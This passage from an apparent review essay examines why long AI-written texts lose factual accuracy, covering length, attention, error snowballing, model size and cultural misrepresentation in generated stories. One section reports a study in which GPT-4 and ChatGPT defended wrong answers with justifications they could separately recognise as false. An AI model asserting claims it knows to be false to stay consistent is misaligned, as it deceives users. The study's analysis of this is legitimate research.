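A long text could also become less accurate simply because the model has more of its own writing to take into account at each step. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two biographical passages in one output. The first was about the person's early life or personal life, and its length varied. They scored only the second, which was always about the person's career and about 200 words long.

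The career passage had a precision of 92.50% after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. With personal life as the first topic, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450. These differences are far too small to explain the four-point fall in the length experiment.

Career passages in the test were no worse after 400 words of other text than after 100. But every passage followed at least 100 words, so the test doesn't show whether writing one on its own would be better, which matters for writing in parts. It also doesn't cover the lengths at which people would normally consider dividing a text, such as a report of several thousand words.

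In one of Amit and colleagues' tasks, a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so a program can check every letter of a long answer. They estimated the effect of the answer's length separately from the effect of earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell as the answer grew, but 95% of the eventual drop had occurred by about the 67th letter. If biographies behaved similarly, most of the drop would occur before Zhao and colleagues' first measurement. But this task requires the model to keep its place in a long sequence, which recalling someone's career does not, so the result may not apply to biographies.

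*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) provides evidence closer to biography. It compares asking for the same facts in separate questions and in a single prompt. Models did worse on the combined prompt, and the later a fact came in the prompt, the less often they got it right. Running out of reliable facts can't easily explain this, because the prompt fixes which facts the model must give, so it can't choose the easy ones. The paper attributes the result to the growing load of handling several requests at once. A list of factual questions differs from a request for a flowing biography, but the result is a reason not to rule out that the surrounding text affects accuracy.

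### More words on the same topic

Zhao and colleagues' second test varied how much GPT-4o had to write about each topic in a single output. In both conditions, the model wrote two 400-word outputs about a person. In the first, one output covered the person's early life and the other covered their career. In the second, each output had 200 words on each topic, with early life first in one and career first in the other.

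For all three pairs of topics tested, precision was higher when one output covered both topics than when each topic had its own output. It was 88.27% against 86.02% for early life and career, and 85.35% against 82.49% for early life and personal life. These were the smallest and largest gains, at 2.25 and 2.86 points. Each topic appears in two of the pairs, so the three results aren't independent.

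In an example from the paper, GPT-4o described the actor Doug Sheehan's early life in 200 words and in 400 words. In the shorter text, it wrote that he grew up in Southern California. In the longer one, it called the region "vibrant and culturally rich" and added that Sheehan had come into contact with the entertainment industry at a young age, a detail that reads like an inference from where he lived.

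The result is good evidence that precision falls when a model has to write more about one topic. It is easy to misread as evidence about dividing a text. The two-topic condition asks for the same 200 words on each topic twice, so its two outputs probably repeat many of the same well-known facts. The one-topic condition needs 400 words of different material on each topic. To measure the effect of division, one would have to keep the words per topic fixed and change only the number of outputs:

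| Condition | Words on each topic | Precision, early life and career |
|---|---|---|
| Each topic in its own 400-word output | 400 | 86.02% |
| Both topics in one 400-word output | 200 | 88.27% |
| Each topic in its own 200-word output | 200 | not tested |

The second and third rows are the right comparison for judging the effect of writing in parts. The first two rows appear to favour the joint output, but only because the separate outputs had to go into twice as much detail.

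The topic seems to matter more than either condition. In the first test, 200-word career passages scored about 92.4%. If they did equally well here, and both halves of the output contained the same number of facts, the early-life passages scored only about 84%. Sources tend to cover a minor public figure's career in more detail than their childhood, so a model has less information about the childhood, and an evaluator finds less evidence to confirm what the model writes.

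### Attention and the source document

A model writing from a document can correctly state a fact that was not in its training data if it uses the document. Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention weights to find the cause of weak endings.

Attention is the step by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a relevance score for every token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If s₁ to s_n are the scores, the weight on token j is

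w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n)).

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model mixes the information from the tokens in these proportions. It does this many times in parallel and in many successive layers, with different weights each time.

Researchers studying models that describe images had reported that attention shifts from the image to the model's own words as a description gets longer. Yang and colleagues looked for a similar shift in summaries. They divided the document and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. They report that Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence as to the first or middle one. Mistral 7B, whose long summaries mostly kept their quality to the end, gave all three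 similar amounts.

It isn't clear whether this measure is of attention to the last sentence or attention from it. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so only the last sentence's own tokens can attend to that sentence. The paper's appendix describes the measure as how much each block contributes to writing a sentence, which would mean that Llama drew more heavily on the measured blocks when writing its last sentence. The argument about drifting from the source holds only if this second reading is right and the extra attention went to the summary rather than the document.

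Some shift of attention towards the summary is also unavoidable. When the model writes the first sentence, there is almost no summary to attend to. After it has written 1,000 tokens of summary for a 7,000-token document, a model that attended evenly to all tokens would give 12.5% of its attention to the summary.

Even a clear difference between Llama and Mistral would be only a correlation across two models, which differ in training data and in many other ways that could affect both attention and accuracy. The attention pattern could also be a result of the kind of ending the model writes. If Llama tends to end with a general conclusion, writing it would require attention to the earlier text, and the scoring method would mark it down. A large attention weight on a token doesn't show that the token had much influence, because the information stored there may hardly change the result. To establish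 a cause, researchers would have to reduce the weights on the summary while the model writes and see whether its endings improve.

Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that accumulated text is not the main problem. For 7,000-token documents, Llama's short summaries averaged 279 words and its long ones 834. The last fifth scored 9.25 points below the rest in the short summaries and 10.0 points below in the long ones, so three times as much text made little difference. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The body gives Llama a different set of scores for long summaries, which the appendix assigns to GPT-4o mini, but Llama's endings are weak in both sets.) Whatever protected Mistral's long summaries from weak endings did not protect its short ones, which had them at seven of the eight document lengths.

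Yang and colleagues also tried AdaCAD, which adjusts the model's word choices to follow the document more closely. It raised the average score of the first four fifths of Llama's summaries from 0.74 to 0.80, but the score for the last fifth stayed at 0.64. If the endings were weak because the model relied too little on the document, they should have improved too. However, AdaCAD doesn't change the attention weights directly, so this is not a decisive test.

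### What each cause predicts for writing in parts

If fact exhaustion is the main cause, accuracy depends on the amount of detail on each topic, not the number of outputs. Suppose a model gets 95% of its first ten facts on any topic right and 85% of all further ones. With these invented figures, going from 20 to 40 facts on a topic lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, about as much as doubling the words did in Zhao and colleagues' second test.

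| Plan | Facts per topic | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two topics in one output | 20 | 90% |
| Two topics in two outputs | 20 | 90% |
| Two topics in two outputs, each twice as long | 40 | 87.5% |
| Four topics in one output or in four | 10 | 95% |

Dividing the text could help indirectly if the outline leads the model to cover more topics briefly. It could also do harm if, for example, the outline assigns 500 words to every section and the model knows only two facts about a person's childhood. Fetching documents for each part would give the model new facts to use, but a single long output could use the same documents.

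If a growing load from the surrounding text causes the decline in accuracy, separate outputs should be more accurate even when they contain the same facts. The gain would depend on how early the load takes effect. If most of the decline comes within the first hundred words or so, a 500-word part goes through nearly all of it, and starting a new part restores accuracy for only a few sentences.

If errors come from drifting from the source, writing in parts should help when the prompt for each part contains the relevant source passages and little of the model's own text. Much of that benefit could disappear if the prompt also includes all the earlier parts, which writers often add to keep the text consistent. Shorter parts alone may not be enough, since even Llama's 279-word summaries were weak at the end.

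## Whether one error leads to the next

A mistake may also cause further mistakes. Suppose a model writes that Marta Ilves, the invented botanist, studied in Riga, when she studied in Tartu. Because the false statement is now part of its input, the model may go on to name a professor in Riga who taught her. This is error carry-over, which many papers call snowballing. It would be a direct reason to write in parts, because errors can't carry over from text that a part's prompt leaves out.

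Carry-over means that the error rate goes up after an error. In simple accumulation, errors are independent, so the last fact is as likely to be right as the first. A long text is still unlikely to be free of errors, as in the earlier calculation for a biography of 60 facts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying this calculation to every token, arguing that tokens are not equally risky and that reliability depends on a small number of decision points.

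### Defending a wrong answer

The term "snowballing" comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third of the questions were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6%.

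GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made claims they could identify as false to stay consistent with the first word of their answers.

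They explain the wrong first word by the limited computation a model does for each token, which isn't enough to test whether a large number is prime. A model that answers before working the problem out is partly guessing, and its explanation then has to fit the guess. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. Even so, most of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false step that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

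The rejection rates may be somewhat too high. The correct answer to nearly all the follow-up questions was "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes.

This work is now mainly of historical interest. Both models were replaced long ago, and many newer ones reason before they answer. A biography also rarely opens with a conclusion that the rest of the text has to support. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, but did not test for it.

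### Errors that cluster without causing one another

The simplest way to test whether one error leads to the next in longer texts is to count how often one error follows another. But errors also cluster on hard topics, so a high count doesn't prove that one error caused the next. In the two hypothetical cases below, every error is independent of the one before it.

| Invented case | Error rates | Next fact wrong after a right one | Next fact wrong after a wrong one | Ratio |
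|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the biographies concern famous people, half obscure ones | 1% and 18% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 2.0 |
| One biography, half on a career and half on a childhood | 5% and 30% | 15.6% | 26.4% | 1.7 |

In the first case, an error means the text is probably about an obscure person, so another error is more likely. In the second, an error means the text has probably reached the person's childhood, so another error is again more likely. The error rate nearly doubles after an error in both cases, even though one error does not cause the next.

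Zhao and colleagues removed the first kind of clustering from their GPT-4o biographies. They turned each biography into a series of numbers, with x_t = 1 if fact t was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, and computed the correlation between facts k places apart:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the error rate of that biography. Subtracting it prevents differences between famous and obscure subjects from creating a correlation. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

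Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but when errors are rare, a correlation of 0.1 can mean that a fact is roughly twice as likely to be wrong after an error as after a supported fact. If the error rate is p and the correlation between neighbouring facts is r, the chance of an error is p + r(1 − p) after an error and p(1 − r) after a supported fact. With p at 9% and r at 0.1, these chances are 18% and 8%.

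The effect on the whole text is still small. If the entire correlation came from carry-over, removing it would lower the error rate from 9% to about 8%. Dividing the text would lower the rate much less, because it separates only the facts on either side of each break. A biography of 60 facts written in five parts has four breaks, so it would have about 4 × 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.04 fewer errors, out of more than five.

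Some of the correlation probably comes from the way evaluators split sentences, which turns a single invention, such as Ilves's medal of 1972, into two neighbouring false facts. Clustering by topic would tend to produce a correlation over longer distances as well, but Zhao and colleagues didn't find one.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) reports what looks like a stronger effect. Chakrabarti tested open models from three families, with their reasoning mode off, and checked their claims using Claude with web search. The analysis of neighbouring claims covers four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on LongFact++, an extended set of LongFact prompts. It is limited here to answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce clustering by topic.

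| Model | Next claim unsupported after a supported one | Next claim unsupported after an unsupported one | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

From 1.7B upwards, the error rate after an error stays about 20 points higher than the rate after a supported claim. Chakrabarti emphasises the ratio of the two rates, which rises with each step up in model size. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, so the same 20-point difference is larger relative to that rate.

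Without the restriction to mixed answers, the ratios run from 1.28 to 2.85, and the differences are at least twice as large. Much of the raw pattern therefore comes from some answers being much worse than others. The restriction doesn't fully remove this effect, because an answer with 10% errors and one with 80% errors both count as mixed. It also doesn't account for hard and easy topics within the same answer, which alone produced a ratio of 1.7 in the invented biography.

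These figures and those of Zhao and colleagues are closer than they seem. The difference between the two error rates is roughly the neighbour correlation, so Chakrabarti's three larger models have a correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4o. Chakrabarti didn't subtract each answer's own error rate, which could explain some of the gap. The models also differ greatly in accuracy.

### Planting an error and repairing one

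Researchers can separate carry-over from clustering by changing an early statement while keeping the subject the same. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false and had the model continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision with original opening | Precision with false opening |
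|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The false opening did not set off a run of errors. The second sentence was half a point worse, but the text after the first sentence was slightly better overall. GPT-4o also gave slightly fewer facts after the first sentence, 58.6 instead of 60.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the false opening changed the structure of some biographies and led the model to leave out details.

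The test might miss carry-over from more consequential mistakes. Little else in a biography depends on whether an actor was born in 1942 or 1943, whereas a false profession or home country would affect many more sentences. The researchers also planted the errors, and GPT-4o may well have learned the true dates in training. The model's own mistakes are more likely to involve facts it hasn't learned, so it couldn't return to the correct version later in the text.

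Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether correcting a model's own mistake reduces later errors. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and selected 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

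Sadi and colleagues also replaced the original wrong fact with a different wrong one, and the results suggest that the apparently strong carry-over was not caused by the first fact being false. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. If the first fact being false had caused the later errors, the new wrong fact should have caused about as many as the original.

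The selection of answers probably explains part of the drop. Sadi and colleagues chose answers that already had errors after the first one, so almost any change that made the model write something new was likely to reduce those later errors. They do not determine whether the replacement stopped the model from elaborating on the original fact, or whether some later errors were separate inventions that the model happened not to repeat.

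When asked each question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. This suggests they mostly lacked correct information about these subjects, which fits fact exhaustion better than the situation Zhang and colleagues described, in which a model continues to support a mistake even though it has the correct information. The result is a weak guide to long articles by large models, because a single 7-billion-parameter model supplied 72 of the 111 answers and the answers were short, with about 29 words after the first error.

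In both experiments, later text was about equally accurate whether the early statement was true or false. This held for GPT-4o's biographies and for the repaired answers. A false detail could still lead to another that depends on it, as with the professor in Riga, but such cases were too rare to show up in the averages.

### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the claim that bigger language models are less reliable. This claim is based on the relative increase in the error rate from the start of an answer to its end. The table gives Chakrabarti's starting rates and relative increases for Qwen3 on LongFact++, and the final rates calculated from them.

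| Model | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Error rate at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model has by far the largest relative rise in errors, but it is still more accurate at the end of an answer than the two smallest models are at the start. Over whole answers, 75.2% of its claims were supported, against 37.1% for the smallest. It is still the best choice among these models.

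The relative measure also exaggerates degradation in models that start with few errors. A rise of 17 percentage points is a 153% increase from 11.1% but only a 27% increase from 63.0%. The problem is worse with biographies, which produced the paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation. That figure appears to compare Qwen3-1.7B, whose error rate rose by 5.8%, with Qwen3-32B, whose rate rose by 229.6%. The smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

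There is still some evidence that larger models degrade more. From the start to the end of an answer, the odds of an error (unsupported claims per supported claim) grew about 1.5-fold for Qwen3-0.6B and about 3.1-fold for Qwen3-32B. Odds, unlike percentages, have no upper limit. But the rise doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones, because a model that gives its best-known facts first would show the same pattern.

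Chakrabarti's explanation depends on a quantity called "risk", which is not the probability of an error. It measures how a model's word choices differ from those of a stronger reference model, which the paper calls an oracle. For each token x that could come next, let p_M be the probability the model gives it and p_O the probability the reference model gives it. Their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

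Averaging over the tokens the model might select, weighted by its own probabilities, gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

The paper calls the first term on the right squared bias and the second risk. Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and gives 1931 and 1934 a 50% chance each, while the reference gives them 80% and 20%. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.47 for 1931 and 0.92 for 1934. The average is 0.22 and the variance is 0.48. If the reference had also given each year 50%, the average and variance would both be zero. High risk therefore means that the model gives some candidates a lower probability than the reference does and others a higher one.

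At the start of a false claim, risk and the model's own uncertainty both jump. The uncertainty halves within about one token, while the square root of risk takes between three and five. Chakrabarti's interpretation is that selecting a wrong token turns a temporary disagreement into a fixed premise, which the model then continues with confidence. (The consequences for methods that detect errors from uncertainty come up later, with the checking of parts.)

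To test this, Chakrabarti reduced the risk while the model was writing. The larger reference model ran alongside and computed its own probabilities at each step. Whenever it strongly favoured a token that the writing model underrated, the procedure changed the writing model's probabilities over the next few tokens to

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes tokens with unusual disagreement less likely, and ν keeps the average where it was. In the best-performing settings, the target was to halve the variance. The model then carried on writing, and the verifier checked the rest of its answer.

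The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers were about as long as before and contained at most about 10% fewer claims, so the models didn't get better scores by saying much less. Raising the variance gave no similar benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that merely disturbing the text wasn't enough.

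This is good evidence that small changes to word choice can prevent many errors, but weaker evidence that one error leads to the next. The procedure intervened throughout the answer, at 16 to 48 of about 256 tokens, so it could have stopped many new errors directly as well as preventing one error from causing another. The stronger model also determined when to intervene, so the procedure used knowledge that the writing model lacks.

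Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes the reductions as an upper limit, not as what a usable method would achieve. Anyone able to run the stronger model at every step could also have it write the text. The test used only about 20 answers for each of the Qwen3 and OLMo models.

A second version of the experiment came closer to testing whether one error leads to the next. It changed only the tokens between one unsupported claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti selected only answers that had a second error, so any new continuation could only do as well or better. For Qwen3-8B, the procedure prevented 33% to 39% of second errors, but in the earlier count, half of that model's claims after an error were supported without any intervention. Letting the model write the passage again might have prevented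 as many.

### Texts that already contain many errors

A single false date does little harm to a biography, but a long run of mistakes may do more. Amit and colleagues studied whether errors lead to further errors using SALT, their collection of tasks with exact answers, on which they tested more than 50 models. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the following items were right. Difficult problems could also produce this pattern, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task, in which a model replaces each letter with its partner.

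Researchers changed some of the letters a model had already written, making some correct ones wrong and some wrong ones correct, and then had the model rewrite a later letter. The changes did not affect which later letter was correct, because that depends only on the input. Making earlier letters wrong lowered the chance that the later letter was correct by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting earlier letters raised it by 12 points. When each was adjusted for the other, the accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

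This is much clearer evidence of carry-over than any from biographies, and the effect reaches much further back. The difference is probably due to the task. Every letter follows the same rule, so earlier letters, including wrong ones, serve as examples of how to apply it. A wrong year of birth in a biography isn't an example the model could follow when it names the next award.

The experiment also helps to separate carry-over from length. In a statistical model of the results, accuracy fell by about 50 points as the answer grew longer. It still fell by 43 points after adjusting for whether earlier letters were correct, so earlier errors accounted for little of the decline. Amit and colleagues did not assign answer lengths at random, so the decline is associated with length but may not be caused by it.

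Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that earlier errors made later ones more likely in a different mechanical task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn of a conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

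Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in earlier turns rose. Larger models handled a long, correct history much better than smaller ones, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Removing the earlier turns from the input reduced the problem, which supports the idea behind writing in parts, at least for this kind of task.

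Errors in repetitive tasks don't always affect one another strongly. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long exact-answer tasks fell faster than independent errors would predict. But its fitted accumulation factors were only 1.003 to 1.10, where 1 means independent errors.

Reasoning seems to help, though not always. In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

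Earlier mistakes are harder to ignore when they concern the question the model is now answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%. The drop was smaller for GPT-5 (87.5% to 81.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (94.2% to 90.4%).

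Cheng and colleagues found that the damage usually continued even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. The exception was MMLU, which depends more on knowledge than the other tests. This is encouraging for factual writing, because a model may be able to discard a statement that is labeled as false. In an ordinary long text, however, the earlier errors are not labeled.

A model may also repeat an earlier error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Similarly, in a long article, a wrong founding date in the introduction could appear again in the history section. This kind of error can occur only when a later passage returns to the same fact, which most sentences in a biography don't do.

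Errors may have more opportunity to spread in research systems that search the web over many steps, because a false finding can determine what the system looks for next. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced links between false claims and later errors that appeared to depend on them. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the early stage of the work. Early errors aren't necessarily more harmful in themselves, since they also have more later steps to affect. The links also don't prove that correcting the first error would have prevented the later ones.

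When a model writes a text in parts, the important choice is what each prompt includes. If the prompt for the history section leaves out the introduction, a wrong founding date there cannot influence the new section, though the model may make the same mistake again if it has learned the wrong date. Including the introduction means the model can copy the error. Correcting each part before adding it to the next prompt would avoid both problems if the check caught the mistake, but the benefit would then come from checking as well as from writing in parts.

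## What goes wrong in long texts about a particular culture

The experiments on length and carry-over mostly count wrong dates, places and names, which a checker can compare with a source. Writing about a culture contains such errors too, such as a market that the town doesn't have, but it can also portray the culture badly without stating anything false. If every household in a novel set in Chennai wakes to filter coffee and the smell of jasmine, each scene could happen, but a reader from Chennai may still conclude that the author has never lived there. Cultural accuracy therefore also depends on whether the details suit the place and the occasion, which only people who know the culture can judge.

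### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people at an Indian academic institution to read stories by GPT-4 set in their home regions and point out anything inaccurate or odd. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories of cultural misrepresentation.

| Category | Example from a story | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A character visits the "Guntur Uppala Kambam" market in Guntur | There is no such market |
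| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear this jewellery |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | The narrator calls an aunt *phuphaji* | The word means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | A girl gets a paper ticket on a school bus | School buses don't have tickets |
| Unlikely scenario | The whole city of Pune is abuzz over one wedding | No ordinary family's wedding would have this effect |
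| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" | Many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | The floor decorations at a Kolkata wedding are "rangoli" | The Bengali art has its own name, *alpana* |

Factual errors are hallucinations in the broad sense, and cultural inaccuracies usually are too. The story about the wedding guest falsely implies that guests at weddings in Maharashtra wear the *mundavalya*. No source can contradict what this particular guest wears, because the model invented her. A fact-checker could catch the error only by identifying the implied claim and finding a written source that says who wears the *mundavalya*.

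Clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications concern how a text portrays a culture. In the instructions for their later annotation study, Bhagat and colleagues described all three as "not necessarily errors".

Linguistic and logical errors vary in kind. Misspelling Fergusson College in Pune is an ordinary slip, while calling an aunt *phuphaji* gets the word's meaning wrong. A story contradicts itself when a character takes a cab to the airport and arrives at a railway station. The ticket on the school bus is a mistake about how such buses work.

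The categories overlap. The researchers use the sentence about coffee as an example of a cliché, but it is also literally false, because it generalizes to every household. What readers mark also depends on their community. One participant rejected the *Kashi Yatra*, in which a groom pretends to renounce the world, as "not a ritual in our culture", although some Tamil communities do perform it.

### How often Indian readers found them

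For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India. They generated five stories for each annotator, set in that person's town or village, on subjects such as a visit to the local market or a tourist's stay with a family. The stories came from six models and were in English or one of 13 Indian languages. Every prompt asked for about 1,000 words. Annotators marked passages, assigned each to a category and explained their choice.

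They made 2,925 annotations in the 540 stories, or 5.42 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one. Three of the seven categories need not involve an error, so the share of stories containing a false statement may be lower than 88%.

The annotations were also unevenly spread. About 1 story in 8 had none, compared with about 1 in 225 if annotations had fallen at random with an average of 5.42 per story. Either some stories were much worse than others, or some annotators were much stricter. Each annotator read a different set of stories, so the study can't separate these explanations or show how often two people from the same town would agree.

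Compared with English, the number of misrepresentations was 56% higher in the mid-resource languages (Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil) and about four times as high in nine low-resource languages. The low-resource languages include Telugu and Marathi, which have tens of millions of speakers but comparatively little text for training models.

Linguistic inaccuracies rose most. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common category in English, at 0.8 per story, but fell to 0.7 in the mid-resource languages and 0.4 in the low-resource ones. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to a drop in culturally specific items, which are words or phrases for things such as a culture's dishes, garments or rituals. But stories contained about 69 of these items on average, and the median was only 11 lower in the low-resource languages than in English, which is too small a drop to explain why the errors halved.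 Annotators who had to mark many language mistakes may have paid less attention to other errors.

The language effect also appears outside stories. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports higher hallucination rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German. Up to 60% of the Icelandic answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, contained at least one hallucinated token. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because models tend to split words in such languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to find a fault.

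Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of a million or more. Every model except Aya 32B followed this pattern. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most in the smaller places, which suggests that the models had less information about them. Logical errors, which depend less on local knowledge, showed no consistent trend.

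### Stories that name little

The number of misrepresentations is a poor basis for comparing models, as the study's own figures show.

| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Culturally specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
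| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations, but it also named the fewest culturally specific items. Multiplying the number of items by the share misrepresented gives about 3.9 misrepresented items per story for both Llama and Gemini, which leaves about 83 acceptable items in the average Gemini story and about 42 in the average Llama story. A story that mentions "a festive meal" without naming the dishes has less that an annotator could mark as misrepresented.

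Bhagat and colleagues conclude that Llama tends to write generic stories. But they also report that Llama and Gemini both used 2.1 culturally specific items per sentence, which implies roughly 22 sentences in a Llama story and 41 in a Gemini story. Llama may have named fewer items because its stories were shorter rather than more generic.

The percentages are close to the number of annotations divided by the number of items, so they probably include spelling and plot mistakes unrelated to any culturally specific item. The number of misrepresentations is also a weak guide to how readers respond to a story. Relatability ratings fell as misrepresentations increased, but the rank correlation was only −0.27.

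Including many culturally specific items doesn't prove that a story portrays a culture well either, because a model can insert them into a plot it would use for any country. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) calls this templated localization. In its illustration, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, notices that the cashier has given him too much change, and takes it back. The Indian version keeps the plot but changes Mark to Biren, Chicago to Bangalore, baseball to cricket and the sandwich to a samosa, along with a few other words.

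To find out how common this is, the researchers had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities and trained a classifier to identify the nationality of each story. They then deleted the words most closely associated with each nationality until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart. They had to delete between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. The remaining text shared more word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did.

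The small share of distinctive vocabulary is good evidence that the stories differed mainly in names and objects. The increase in similarity is weaker evidence of a shared plot, because deleting the words that differ makes almost any two texts more alike. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were also fairly old or small.

Some faults in portraying a culture appear only across many stories. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) counted 70 male and 19 female protagonists in 93 Urdu stories, although the prompts did not specify a gender. A single story with a male protagonist does not misrepresent Pakistan, so an annotator who reads five stories would have little reason to mark any of them as faulty.

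### Details that do not fit

A real custom or dish can still be wrong for the community in a story. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 19 readers from five African communities: the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. Seven models wrote 199 stories about managing diabetes in everyday life. Each story had four short paragraphs, and an image model illustrated each one.

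The readers marked the words and parts of images that influenced their judgement and labelled each one as connected or not connected to their community. They made 18,805 annotations, about half of them on text. They labelled 14% of the text annotations and 26% of the image annotations as not connected.

Ochieng and colleagues used discussions with the readers to identify eight ways the stories went wrong. One is substitution, where a detail from another community replaces a local one. For example, sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories. Another is hallucination, by which they mean inventing a practice or giving a real term a false meaning. One story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food.

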